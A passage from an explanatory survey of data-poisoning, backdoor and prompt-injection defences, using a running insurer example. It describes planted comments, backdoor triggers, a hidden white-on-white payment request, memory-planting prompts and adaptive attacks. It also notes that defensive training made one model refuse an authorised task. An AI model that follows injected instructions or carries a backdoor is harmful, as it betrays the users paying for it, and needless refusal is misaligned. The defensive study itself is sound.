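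In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined whether planted text would get through a developer's filters. They simulated comments on web pages rather than posting them. In a large public web crawl, 3.4% of pages had comments. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed all filters. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need roughly 190,000 to get 250 into the training data. The filters came from a single open project, and other developers' filters may be stricter. A short comment also contains much less poisoned text than one of Souly and colleagues' documents.

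Graf and colleagues tested whether such comments would matter by training models on text that favoured one company over another. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced this difference from 19.0 to 2.6 percentage points, but in the smallest model it reduced the difference only from 18.6 to 7.4 points.

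Larger models thus lost more of the poison's effect in this experiment but kept more of it in Hu and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning may correct a general preference, which can affect any answer, but may not remove a backdoor, because clean fine-tuning data never contains the trigger. Neither team tested this explanation.

### Provenance and access control

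A team can start protecting its training data by recording where each example came from and limiting who can change it. For example, an insurer can store the claim number, upload date and reviewer's name with every photo, and require two people to approve changes to old labels. It can also store a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If someone discovers a poisoned photo, the insurer can use the records to find other photos from the same source.

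A hash proves only that a file has not changed since someone calculated the hash. If a fraudster uploads a misleading photo and a reviewer mislabels it, the system will preserve the error. Access control does not help either, because claimants are supposed to upload photos.

Web data is harder to control. Some public datasets consist of links, whose content can change after the dataset is published. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers bought expired web addresses that such datasets still listed. Developers could detect replaced content by checking it against stored hashes, but this would not reveal false text that was already on a page when they first collected it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. Graf and colleagues suggest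 separating comments from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. An insurer that rents its language model has to rely on its supplier to take these precautions.

### Filtering

Filters remove duplicates, unreadable files and examples that do not fit the rest. For instance, a program can compare each photo with the 20 most similar ones in the training set. If a photo of a crushed door is labelled "minor" and the similar photos are all labelled "severe", a reviewer should check it.

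Filtering has to be almost perfect if a small number of poisoned examples is enough to compromise a model. A filter that catches 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents leaves 250. If it also wrongly removes 1% of 100 million clean documents, it discards a million of them. A stricter filter catches more poisoned examples but also removes more rare, clean ones, such as the first photos of a new car model.

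Poisoned text may also look ordinary. Graf and colleagues found that planted comments passed the filters about as often as natural ones. They also had a language model rewrite the text, as some developers do to improve quality. This removed unnatural poison such as gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Hu and colleagues hid their rule in ordinary technical prose, so there was no odd format for a filter to detect.

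Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned examples can appear harmless even to someone who tests them by training a model on them. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German words, for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German, even with longer training. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, a copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Checking each dataset separately would miss this attack, so developers should test a model trained on the complete mixture.

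### Robust statistics

Robust statistics limit how far a few bad values can move a result. Suppose five repair estimates are 300, 320, 340, 360 and 380 euros. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 340. If someone changes 380 to 38,000, the mean jumps to 7,864 but the median stays at 340. The median stays within the range of the uncorrupted values if an attacker changes one or two of the five, but an attacker who changes three can set it to any amount.

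Developers can also limit how much a single example affects training. Each example produces a gradient, and the computer normally averages the gradients of many examples. Developers can instead take the median for each parameter, or clip the gradients before averaging them, which means shrinking any gradient that exceeds a fixed length. In a batch of 100 examples with a maximum length of 1, changing one example can then shift the average by at most 0.02, which happens when a gradient of length 1 is reversed.

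These methods work poorly against values that are wrong but not extreme. If the attacker changes both 360 and 380 to 300, the five values become 300, 300, 300, 320 and 340. The median drops by 40 euros, although no value looks unusual. Clipping also does little against hundreds of examples that each have a small effect in the same direction.

A median also works only if most of the values in its group come from clean data. Poisoned photos may be one in 10,000 overall but make up all the photos with the attacker's sticker, so a backdoor can survive. Robust methods can also suppress clean but rare examples. If only a few photos show electric vans, their gradients may look like outliers, and the classifier then learns too little about them.

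### Backdoor detection

If poisoned data has passed these checks, a team can look for signs of it in the trained model or in the inputs the model receives. Souly and colleagues review the main approaches. Some change the model to remove a backdoor, and the others try to find the trigger or stop it from working.

| Approach | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting inputs | Flags unusual words or patterns | Honest inputs are often unusual too |
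| Altering inputs | Rewords text or blurs a photo to destroy the trigger | The alteration may preserve the trigger |
| Reconstructing triggers | Searches for a small addition that causes the same wrong answer on many inputs | The trigger may not be an addition at all |
| Inspecting the model | Compares its internal values with those of clean and poisoned models | A new kind of backdoor may leave different traces |

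For example, a tester might search for the smallest patch that makes the insurer's classifier score every photo as minor. If 20 pixels are enough for "minor" but "severe" needs 2,000, the classifier may have a backdoor. The search is much less useful against the backdoor in *MetaBackdoor*, because the trigger is the length of the input, not suspicious text. Hu and colleagues' file path is visible text, but so ordinary that blocking it would disrupt legitimate work.

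Researchers have also tested many defences under easy conditions. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), most tests poisoned 5% or less of the data, which is realistic for an attacker who can only slip examples into someone else's data. A supplier of a finished model can poison as much as they like, so an insurer that downloads a model should not rely on those results. However, very heavy poisoning can expose a backdoor. In *SilentCall*, testers could detect the backdoor without knowing its trigger once poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones.

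### Voting among separately trained models

The defences described so far can fail against an attack that their developers did not expect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a provable defence that divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote.

A fixed formula assigns each photo to a part using only the photo's own content, so an added photo affects only one model. Training must be deterministic, meaning that the same data always gives the same model. Suppose the insurer trains 1,000 models that sort photos into "severe", "minor" and "unusable", and 620 vote for "severe", 300 for "minor" and 80 for "unusable". In the worst case, each poisoned photo moves one vote from "severe" to "minor", which reduces the 320-vote lead by two. After 160 poisoned photos, the vote is tied at 460 each. The answer therefore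 stays "severe" with up to 160 poisoned photos if ties go to "severe", or up to 159 if ties go to "minor".

In general, let *c* be the winning category and *n* the number of votes for each category. The number of poisoned photos that the answer can survive is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and the extra 1 applies when a rival category would win a tie. The result covers added or removed photos. Altering an existing photo counts as removing one and adding another, so it can affect two models. With 1,000 models the guarantee can never exceed 500 photos, even if all models agree. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that it also covers backdoors if the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data. A sticker that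 hides the dent would violate that assumption.

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Such gaps arise mainly because each model is trained on very little data. If the insurer splits 50,000 photos among 1,000 models, each gets 50, and many models will vote wrongly even without an attack. Splitting the photos into fewer parts makes the models more accurate but lowers the maximum guarantee.

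*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) refined the method by cutting the data into smaller pieces and using each piece in several models. But there may be little room for fundamental improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs *n* clean examples to be accurate, a training set of *N* can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If the insurer's classifier needs 500 photos and has 50,000, the limit is on the order of 100. A vote among 100 models with 500 photos each can tolerate up to 50, which is already close. The conjecture has been proved only in particular cases.

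Voting also takes more computation than using a single model, because the insurer has to run every photo through all 1,000 models. It has to store all of them too. In training, one pass through the data takes about as much work as it would for a single model, because each of the 1,000 models sees only a thousandth of the data.

Splitting the training data leaves too little for each large language model. If 260 billion tokens are split into 1,000 parts, each model gets 260 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 13 million parameters, while the full dataset is enough for one with 13 billion. The smaller model would be far too weak for the insurer's agent. The models would also rarely write identical answers, so they would have to vote on each token, which means running all 1,000 models for every token.

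### Stronger certificates

An attacker who can change only labels is easier to resist, because the photos can still be trusted. Every model can then learn general visual features from all the photos and use only its own part of the labels. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that 1,000 such models keep a certified accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 when an attacker changes 392 labels.

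The standard proof assumes that one wrong label is enough to change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate the actual number needed in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and ties go to the leader. An attacker has to change four votes to win, so the standard proof guarantees that up to three wrong labels can't change the answer. If changing each vote takes 40 wrong labels, the attacker needs 160 and the guarantee rises to 159.

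On CIFAR-10, measured by the median across test images, ten models with this calculation withstood up to 26.5% more wrong labels than 1,000 models with the standard proof. This suggests that splitting the data among so many models is often unnecessary. The main results apply to idealised, infinitely wide neural networks, for which the exact calculation is possible. The calculation does not cover altered photos.

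Gosch and colleagues extended voting to graphs, which are collections of records with links between them. An insurer might link claims that share a phone number or repair shop, and a fraudster could add false links. Splitting a graph's data works badly because graphs often have few labels. Splitting Cora-ML, a standard graph dataset, into 281 parts would leave each part with four labelled records to cover seven categories. Even with only 80 parts, accuracy was close to 40%, compared with about 79% for a single model. In the researchers' solution, each model labels more records and adds likely links, using only its own part of the uncertain data. A false label or link still reaches only one model, so the proof remains valid, and the extra examples make the votes more accurate.

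Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, address backdoors by applying randomised smoothing to training as well as to the input. They train many models on random samples of the data and add noise to the training photos, their labels and the test photo. Their attack budget limits four things: the number of altered training examples, and the size of the change to each training photo, each label and the test photo. The attacker may alter examples but not add or remove any.

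Sampling alone removes much of the attacker's influence. If 10 of 50,000 photos are poisoned and each model trains on 500 random draws, about 90% of the models train on no poisoned photos. The noise limits how much the poisoned photos can affect the rest. This guarantee is more precise than one that limits only the number of poisoned photos, but the insurer has to justify all four limits, and the proof doesn't cover an attacker who exceeds any of them.

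Sosnin and colleagues calculate ranges that cover every parameter value training could reach under the permitted poisoning, much as interval bounds do for a network's scores. This avoids training many models and can certify an ordinary model, but the ranges widen with every training step. Mohgaonkar and colleagues object that the ranges become useless after a few steps, especially when there are many categories.

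### The best achievable error under targeted poisoning

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, asked how well any learning method could do against an attacker who sees the training data and the case the model will have to judge, then corrupts a share η of the training examples. The answer depends on how flexible the class of rules is, as measured by its VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For rules that set a single threshold on dent depth, *d* is 1.

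If some rule in the class is always right, the best achievable error is proportional to *d*η. If no rule is perfect, the best achievable error is about √(*d*η) higher than the best rule's error, ignoring logarithmic factors. With *d* = 10 and 0.1% of the data poisoned, these come to 1% and 10%, leaving out constants. An insurer will normally have no perfect rule, because identical-looking dents can need different repairs, so a small share of poisoned data can do considerable harm.

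The second result requires a method that makes some choices at random. To see why, suppose a fair coin has landed heads in 505 of 1,000 tosses, and a simple method predicts whichever side has come up more often. If an attacker knows that the next toss will be heads, they change six recorded heads to tails, and the method predicts tails. If they know it will be tails, they change nothing, and the method predicts heads. The prediction is wrong in both cases, although the attacker has falsified at most 0.6% of the data.

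A randomised method could predict heads with a probability that rises steadily from 0, when 45% of the recorded tosses are heads, to 1, when 55% are. The same six changes then shift the probability by only 6 percentage points. Widening the range, *w*, reduces the attacker's gain, which is about η/*w*, but causes more wrong guesses when the coin really is biased, an increase in error of about *w*. These two effects are equal when *w* = √η, which is where the square root comes from.

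If the attacker corrupts a fixed number of examples, η and the possible harm both shrink as the insurer collects more honest data. This result assumes that the targeted case comes from the same source as the honest data. More honest claims can therefore protect an ordinary dent from targeted poisoning, but they contain no evidence about a sticker that only the attacker uses. The theory is thus consistent with the finding that 250 poisoned documents work regardless of the amount of clean text.

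## Protecting a system that reads untrusted documents and messages

Data poisoning takes effect only after a model trains on the poisoned data. An attacker can influence the insurer's agent sooner, because the agent reads new text with every claim. The letter, its attachments and the documents the search returns all go into the model's input, and text planted in any of them can affect the next decision.

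### Why data can act as instructions

Costa, Köpf and colleagues explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that an agent's whole conversation, from the developer's instructions to the results of tool calls, reaches the model as a single string. Markers show who sent each message, but the model processes them as text and calculates its output from the whole string. Training makes the model more likely to follow the user than a retrieved document, but no code enforces this. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but they can't do this with a language model because it receives both in the same string.

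Many instructions in documents are legitimate, so ignoring them all would not solve the problem. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a message that asks the reader to enter a code sent to their inbox. The insurer's agent likewise has to follow a policy clause that requires a police report for stolen parts. The model therefore has to work out which instructions belong to its task, and it can get this wrong.

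Attackers can plant false content or hidden instructions in the documents and messages a system reads. False content can make the system give wrong answers, for instance when someone plants a clause that covers damage the real policy excludes. Hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection, can make the system take actions the attacker chose, for instance when text in a claim letter makes it send money to a stranger. False content can also lead to a wrong payment, but a rule that keeps the system to its normal procedure would not prevent this, because the system is already following that procedure with wrong facts.

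### A planted document must be retrieved and believed

A typical search program turns the question and every stored document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and picks the documents whose embeddings point in the direction closest to the question's. If each embedding had only two numbers, a question might be (0.6, 0.8), a clause on hail (0.8, 0.6) and a memo on office parking (1, 0). Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results gives a similarity to the question of 0.96 for the clause and 0.60 for the memo, so the clause ranks higher.

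False content has to pass this search and then outweigh the other documents in the model's answer:

$$P(\text{wrong answer}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{believed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

If the search returns a planted clause for 80% of relevant questions and the model relies on it in half of those cases, the attack works on 40% of relevant questions. The insurer can reduce the first percentage by limiting who may add documents, and the second by ensuring that no single document determines the answer.

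### Answering from each document separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a method that reduces the second factor. The model answers the question several times, each time from a different document or small group of documents, and a program combines the answers. Each planted document can then corrupt only one answer, as with the vote among separately trained models.

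The guarantee is simplest for a yes-or-no question with one document per group. Suppose the search returns *k* = 10 documents and an attacker can plant *k′* = 1. The planted document pushes out the lowest-ranked honest one, so nine honest documents remain. If seven of them lead to "covered" and two to "not covered", the planted document can only change the vote from 7–2 to 7–3. In general, the answer cannot change if

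$$n_{\text{winner}} - n_{\text{runner-up}} > k'$$

where the votes *n* come from the *k* − *k′* honest documents that remain. The attacker may know the whole system and write anything in the planted documents.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "the excess is 150 euros" and "customers pay the first 150 euros" mean the same thing. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the documents again. If a keyword must appear in at least two answers to be kept, one planted document cannot introduce a new keyword. It can only add the second mention of a keyword that appears in exactly one answer from the other documents. The researchers ran the model on every set of keywords that an attacker could produce in this way and recorded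 the worst result.

On a set of questions about current news, RobustRAG had a clean accuracy of 71% and a certified accuracy of 38%, compared with 69% and no certified accuracy for ordinary retrieval. In tests with actual attacks, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%. The main tests allowed one planted document among ten. Calculating certified accuracy requires knowing which documents are honest, so an insurer can use the 38% figure to assess the method in advance, but not to determine whether a particular answer is safe during an attack.

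The method also needs several documents that independently contain the answer. Xiang and colleagues note that no method can guarantee a correct answer if planted documents outnumber useful ones and there is no other reliable information. The insurer may have ten suitable documents for a general question about hail, but it has only one for Marta's claim, her current policy, so a single forged copy would tie the vote. The insurer should therefore fetch her policy by customer number from a store that only authorised staff can change.

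Answering from each document separately also works badly when a question needs two documents, such as a policy and its later amendment. Putting more documents in each group helps, but a planted document then spoils a larger share of the answers. The newer *PRA-RAG* (2026) method draws several subsets of three texts from the eight that the search returns, so a text can be combined with different others. Its default test includes one poisoned text among the eight.

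### Planted records in an intrusion detector

*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that sorts network traffic into ten categories, nine of them suspicious or hostile. For each new connection, it retrieves the five most similar records from a store of 2,000 labelled ones, and a language model chooses the category.

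The simulated attacker added records of real attacks labelled "benign". These ranked highly in searches because everything except the label was accurate. The defence compared each record with the average record of every category. If a record labelled "benign" was closer to the average of an attack category than to the benign average, the defence moved it down the ranking.

The researchers measured performance by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each category equal weight.

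| Share of poisoned records | Score without defence | Score with defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

With the defence, the system kept 100% of its clean score at 1% poisoning and 57% at 30%. Apurba and colleagues describe this as recovery, but the system kept 62% at 30% poisoning without any defence, so the defence made the result slightly worse at that level. They acknowledge that moving suspicious records down can also displace useful ones. The system was weak even without an attack, and an older method based on decision trees did better on the same traffic, scoring 0.678. One or two poisoned records in the store of 2,000 had no effect.

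The researchers also inserted hidden instructions into a retrieved record. These changed the category in 0.6% to 2.4% of cases when the model also saw four clean records, and in 35% to 55% when it saw only the altered one. The clean records explain the low rates, because the defence only reorders records. Additional documents probably protect an agent less well, because clean documents can contradict a false category but rarely contain anything that contradicts a request for an extra payment.

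### Instructions that persist in memory

Many assistants store notes about a user and include them in the input of later conversations. If an instruction from an untrusted document gets into these notes, it can affect every later answer, even after the document is gone.

Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts that tried to advertise a company by adding it to an assistant's memory, usually as a trusted source. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one of the companies sold security products. Their websites had a button that offered an AI summary of the page. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked the assistant to summarize the page and to remember the company permanently.

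These figures are counts of attempts, and Microsoft doesn't say how many users' assistants saved a note or changed a recommendation. It writes that the attempts' success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, behaviour that people had reported earlier no longer occurred. Microsoft advises users to check their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise.

If the insurer's agent kept notes, one dishonest letter could make it record that a certain repair shop's invoices need no checking, and the agent could then accept bad invoices from that shop in later claims. The insurer can prevent this by storing the source of each note and refusing to save notes that come from claimants' letters.

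### Marking, training and filtering

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts defences into those that work on the text, on the model and on the execution of tool calls. AgentDojo is a common test for all three. It simulates a workplace where an agent handles banking, travel, messages and office tasks, and some of the data it reads contains hidden instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) used AgentDojo to compare several defences for GPT-4o against one fixed type of attack.

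| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Marking untrusted text | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Repeating the user's task | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Second model that removes suspicious text | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |

The results for CaMeL, which limits the agent's actions, come from its developers' own publication, so the comparison with the other rows is rough.

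Marking means putting special characters around or inside untrusted text and telling the model to treat that text as data. A related method repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. Both add little overhead and work with any model, but they only make the model more likely to stick to the user's task. In this test, marking reduced usefulness by 11 percentage points, while repeating the task did not measurably reduce it.

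Developers can also train the model to resist injected instructions. This protects every application built on the model, but it can make the model too cautious. Dhouib and colleagues asked a model to carry out a password change that the user had authorised. The original model fetched the verification code through its tools and finished the job. After defensive training, the model stopped and asked the user for the code, although it had been told to finish without help. An insurer's agent with the same fault might fail to open an attached invoice because the invoice is mentioned only in the letter and not in the user's instructions.

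Dhouib and colleagues traced this fault to one-sided training, which penalises following bad instructions in tool results but seldom rewards following good ones. Their alternative, RAISED, uses the original model as a teacher:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(f_0(h)\,\|\,f_{\phi}(h')\big)\Big]$$

Here *h* is a clean conversation, and *h′* is either the same conversation or a copy with an injected instruction. *f*₀ and *f*_φ are the probabilities that the original model and the trained model give to each possible next piece of text, and *D* is the divergence from the TRADES loss. The trained model learns to continue an attacked conversation as the original model would continue the clean one. Many training examples also require it to follow legitimate guidance from a tool. On AgentDojo, the training reduced attack success against a model with 12 billion parameters from 39.5% to 1.0%, and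 lowered the model's usefulness without an attack by one point. An earlier training method was equally robust but lowered usefulness by seven points.

Filters check text before or after the model processes it. A detector blocks inputs that look like injections, but in the AgentDojo test it halved the number of tasks completed when there was no attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did better with a second language model that removes suspicious passages and lets the rest through. This still reduced usefulness by nine points, and because the second model reads the untrusted text, attackers can try to manipulate it too. The researchers took its perfect score as a sign that the benchmarks are too easy, and they call for stronger attacks.

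Filters can also screen what leaves the system, for example by removing personal data from a tool call if the task doesn't need it. In the same test, such a filter cut attack success to 18.2%, mainly by preventing data theft. It also removed some details that legitimate tasks needed, and usefulness fell to 70.0%.

### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

The defences described so far try to keep the model from following a hidden instruction. Other designs limit the consequences if it does. Many build on the programmer Simon Willison's pattern of using two language models, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes. One model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. The other reads that text, has no tools and can only return values. According to *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), CaMeL (2025) follows this pattern and also restricts which data may go into each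 tool call.

FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, works in a similar way and labels all data as trusted or untrusted. Anything that the system derives from several pieces of data is untrusted if at least one of them is. For a tool call with arguments 1 to *n*, this gives

$$\ell_{\text{call}} = \ell_{\text{choice}} \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n$$

where ℓ_choice is the label of the decision to use the tool, the other ℓ's are the labels of the arguments, and ⊔ means "untrusted if either is untrusted". Ordinary code checks the result before the tool runs. Under the strictest policy, a call with real consequences goes ahead only if everything in it is trusted. A looser policy might require a trusted recipient for an email but allow untrusted text in the body.

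Suppose Marta's letter asks for 420 euros for her scratched door, and her repair shop has added a line in white on white that requests a second payment to the shop's own account. An unprotected agent reads both requests in one string and may carry out both. The payment cap limits the size of the second payment but not its destination. With a design like FIDES, the claim could proceed as follows:

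1. The planning model sees only the insurer's instruction to process the claim. It chooses the steps: read the letter, find the policy, check the cover and pay.
2. The program fetches the letter, labels it untrusted and stores it. The planning model sees a name for the stored letter but none of its text.
3. The second model reads the letter and fills in a form with fields for the date, the number plate and the amount. The program rejects anything that does not fit the fields.
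4. The program finds the policy with the customer number from Marta's login. It doesn't use the number plate for this, because a false plate in the letter could lead to the wrong policy.
5. The second model compares the letter with the policy clause and may answer only "covered" or "not covered".
6. Before the payment, ordinary code checks that the account comes from Marta's customer record, that the amount is at most 500 euros and that the insurer has not already paid this claim.

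The shop's request fails because the form has no field for another account and the plan has no step for a second payment. But the hidden text may still mislead the second model, which could report 500 euros instead of 420 or answer "covered" when the clause excludes the damage. The design doesn't prevent this, nor does it stop a claimant from getting the same result by lying in the visible text.

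The strictest policy would block even Marta's honest payment, because the amount and the answer about cover both come from an untrusted letter, so the insurer has to allow exceptions for them. Costa and colleagues justify such exceptions by how little information a value can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a whole number of euros up to 500 carries about nine. But exceptions add up, since 20 yes-or-no answers can encode more than a million different messages. *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that Costa and colleagues did not use such exceptions in their tests.

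With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks, attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES, so the protection comes from the checks. The guarantee depends on the user's messages and the tool descriptions being trustworthy, and it doesn't cover information that leaks through the agent's choice of steps. For example, if the agent requests a medical report only for injury claims, anyone who sees the request learns that someone was hurt.

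The policies can be wrong or incomplete. *SPA* (2026) warns that although detailed rules for each tool can express more than simple labels, the guarantee then depends on every rule being correct. If the insurer protects the payment tool but forgets the tool that changes a customer's bank details, an attacker can use the unprotected tool to redirect the money.

These designs reduce usefulness most on tasks in which untrusted text has to determine the next step. For example, an agent cannot work through a to-do list that other people wrote if the list is not allowed to influence its actions. In the AgentDojo comparison, CaMeL completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent when there was no attack. FIDES hides data from the planning model only when the data would make the model's input less trusted. With GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks than a simple agent under the same policy checks,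 and the gain rose to 16% with the stronger model o1. The claims system suits such a design because nearly every claim goes through the same steps.

### Attackers who adapt

Fixed tests overstate the strength of many of these defences, as they did for image classifiers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities attacked 12 defences. Earlier evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers used programs to propose attacks, measure how well each one worked and improve the best. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of the defences.

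The 12 defences relied on added prompts, training, filters or secret checks hidden in the model's input. Marking untrusted text and repeating the user's task had each let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, but the adaptive attack succeeded against them in more than 95% of cases. Against one trained model, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The best of the four filters failed in 71% of cases. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of them, and the human participants between them succeeded in all.

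These attackers had plenty of computing power and detailed feedback, including a filter's confidence score in some tests. A claimant who learns only whether the money arrived would find it much harder to discover an attack that works. The results show that the defences have serious gaps, but not how quickly an ordinary fraudster would find them. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters against unsophisticated attackers. None of the 12 defences restricted the agent's actions as CaMeL and FIDES do, so the experiment is not evidence against those designs.

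### Evaluations from 2026

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RETA, a method intended to train a model to withstand adaptive attacks. The model learns to check whether its next action follows from the user's task, which the attacker cannot change. Most defences instead check whether a text looks like an injection, and an attacker can reword the text until it does not. Another model generates the training attacks and earns a reward for success, plus an additional one for strategies it has not used before.

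Six adaptive attacks on AgentDojo each succeeded against RETA in fewer than 10% of cases. The average success rates were 2.92% and 3.75% for the two models tested, which match 7 and 9 successes in 240 trials (six attacks on each of the 40 cases that the researchers set aside for adaptive testing). The sample is small, and a different kind of attack might succeed more often.

He and colleagues also tested earlier defences. On one model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked in 21.7% of cases on average, and the most successful adaptive attack in 41.8%. Part of this gap may come from the choice of cases, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones only on the 40 they had picked as especially vulnerable.

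Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, studied a different threat, in which a user tries to extract secret codes from the developer's instructions. An attacking model had up to 500 rounds of ten attempts each to improve its approach. Five defences that relied on prompts or input checks failed after 39 to 277 rounds. A simple program that blocked any answer containing parts of the secret instructions leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts.

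That perfect result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scoring program and the filter both looked for the exact text of the instructions. Both would have missed a code revealed in a different form. Most of the researchers also work for a company that sells tests of AI systems. One of their results supports combining weaker defences. With all defences except the output filter in place, only 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked anything, and none revealed a complete code.

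The 2026 studies thus tested very different attackers:

| Study | The attacker wants | The attacker can | Attacks adapt to the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep and colleagues | Secret codes | Chat with the model as a user | Yes |
| He and colleagues | An action the user did not request | Alter data that the agent retrieves and watch what happens | Yes |
| Apurba and colleagues | A wrong category | Add records or insert instructions into one | No |
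| Dhouib and colleagues | An unintended tool call, disclosure or harmful action | Insert text into tool results | No |

Dhouib and colleagues' 1.0% is therefore not comparable with He and colleagues' 2.92%, even though both figures come from AgentDojo. Showing which method is stronger would require testing RAISED against adaptive attacks.

### Figures from a developer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes prompt injection results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. No attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Another model, Mythos 5, had Anthropic's best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark when its system card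 appeared.

This is great progress, but even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. According to the same article, OpenAI conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Earlier results for Opus 4.6 show that an attack's chance of success depends heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. The figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, as reported by VentureBeat. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without those safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, about 99% of attacks would succeed within 25 attempts.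 Some scenarios must therefore be much harder to attack than others.

Safeguards outside the model helped more in a browser. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment against the older Opus 4.5. The attacker's success rate was 8.0% against the model alone and 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards. An insurer should look for attack success rates measured on the same kind of task as its own, with the safeguards it will use and as many attempts as a claimant could make. The developer chose these tests and attackers, so the insurer should also test its own system.

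### Can guardrails ever be complete?

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, who also worked on the NIST taxonomy, argues that no set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. He bases this on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of mathematical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He defines a guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify the statement's proof. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words.

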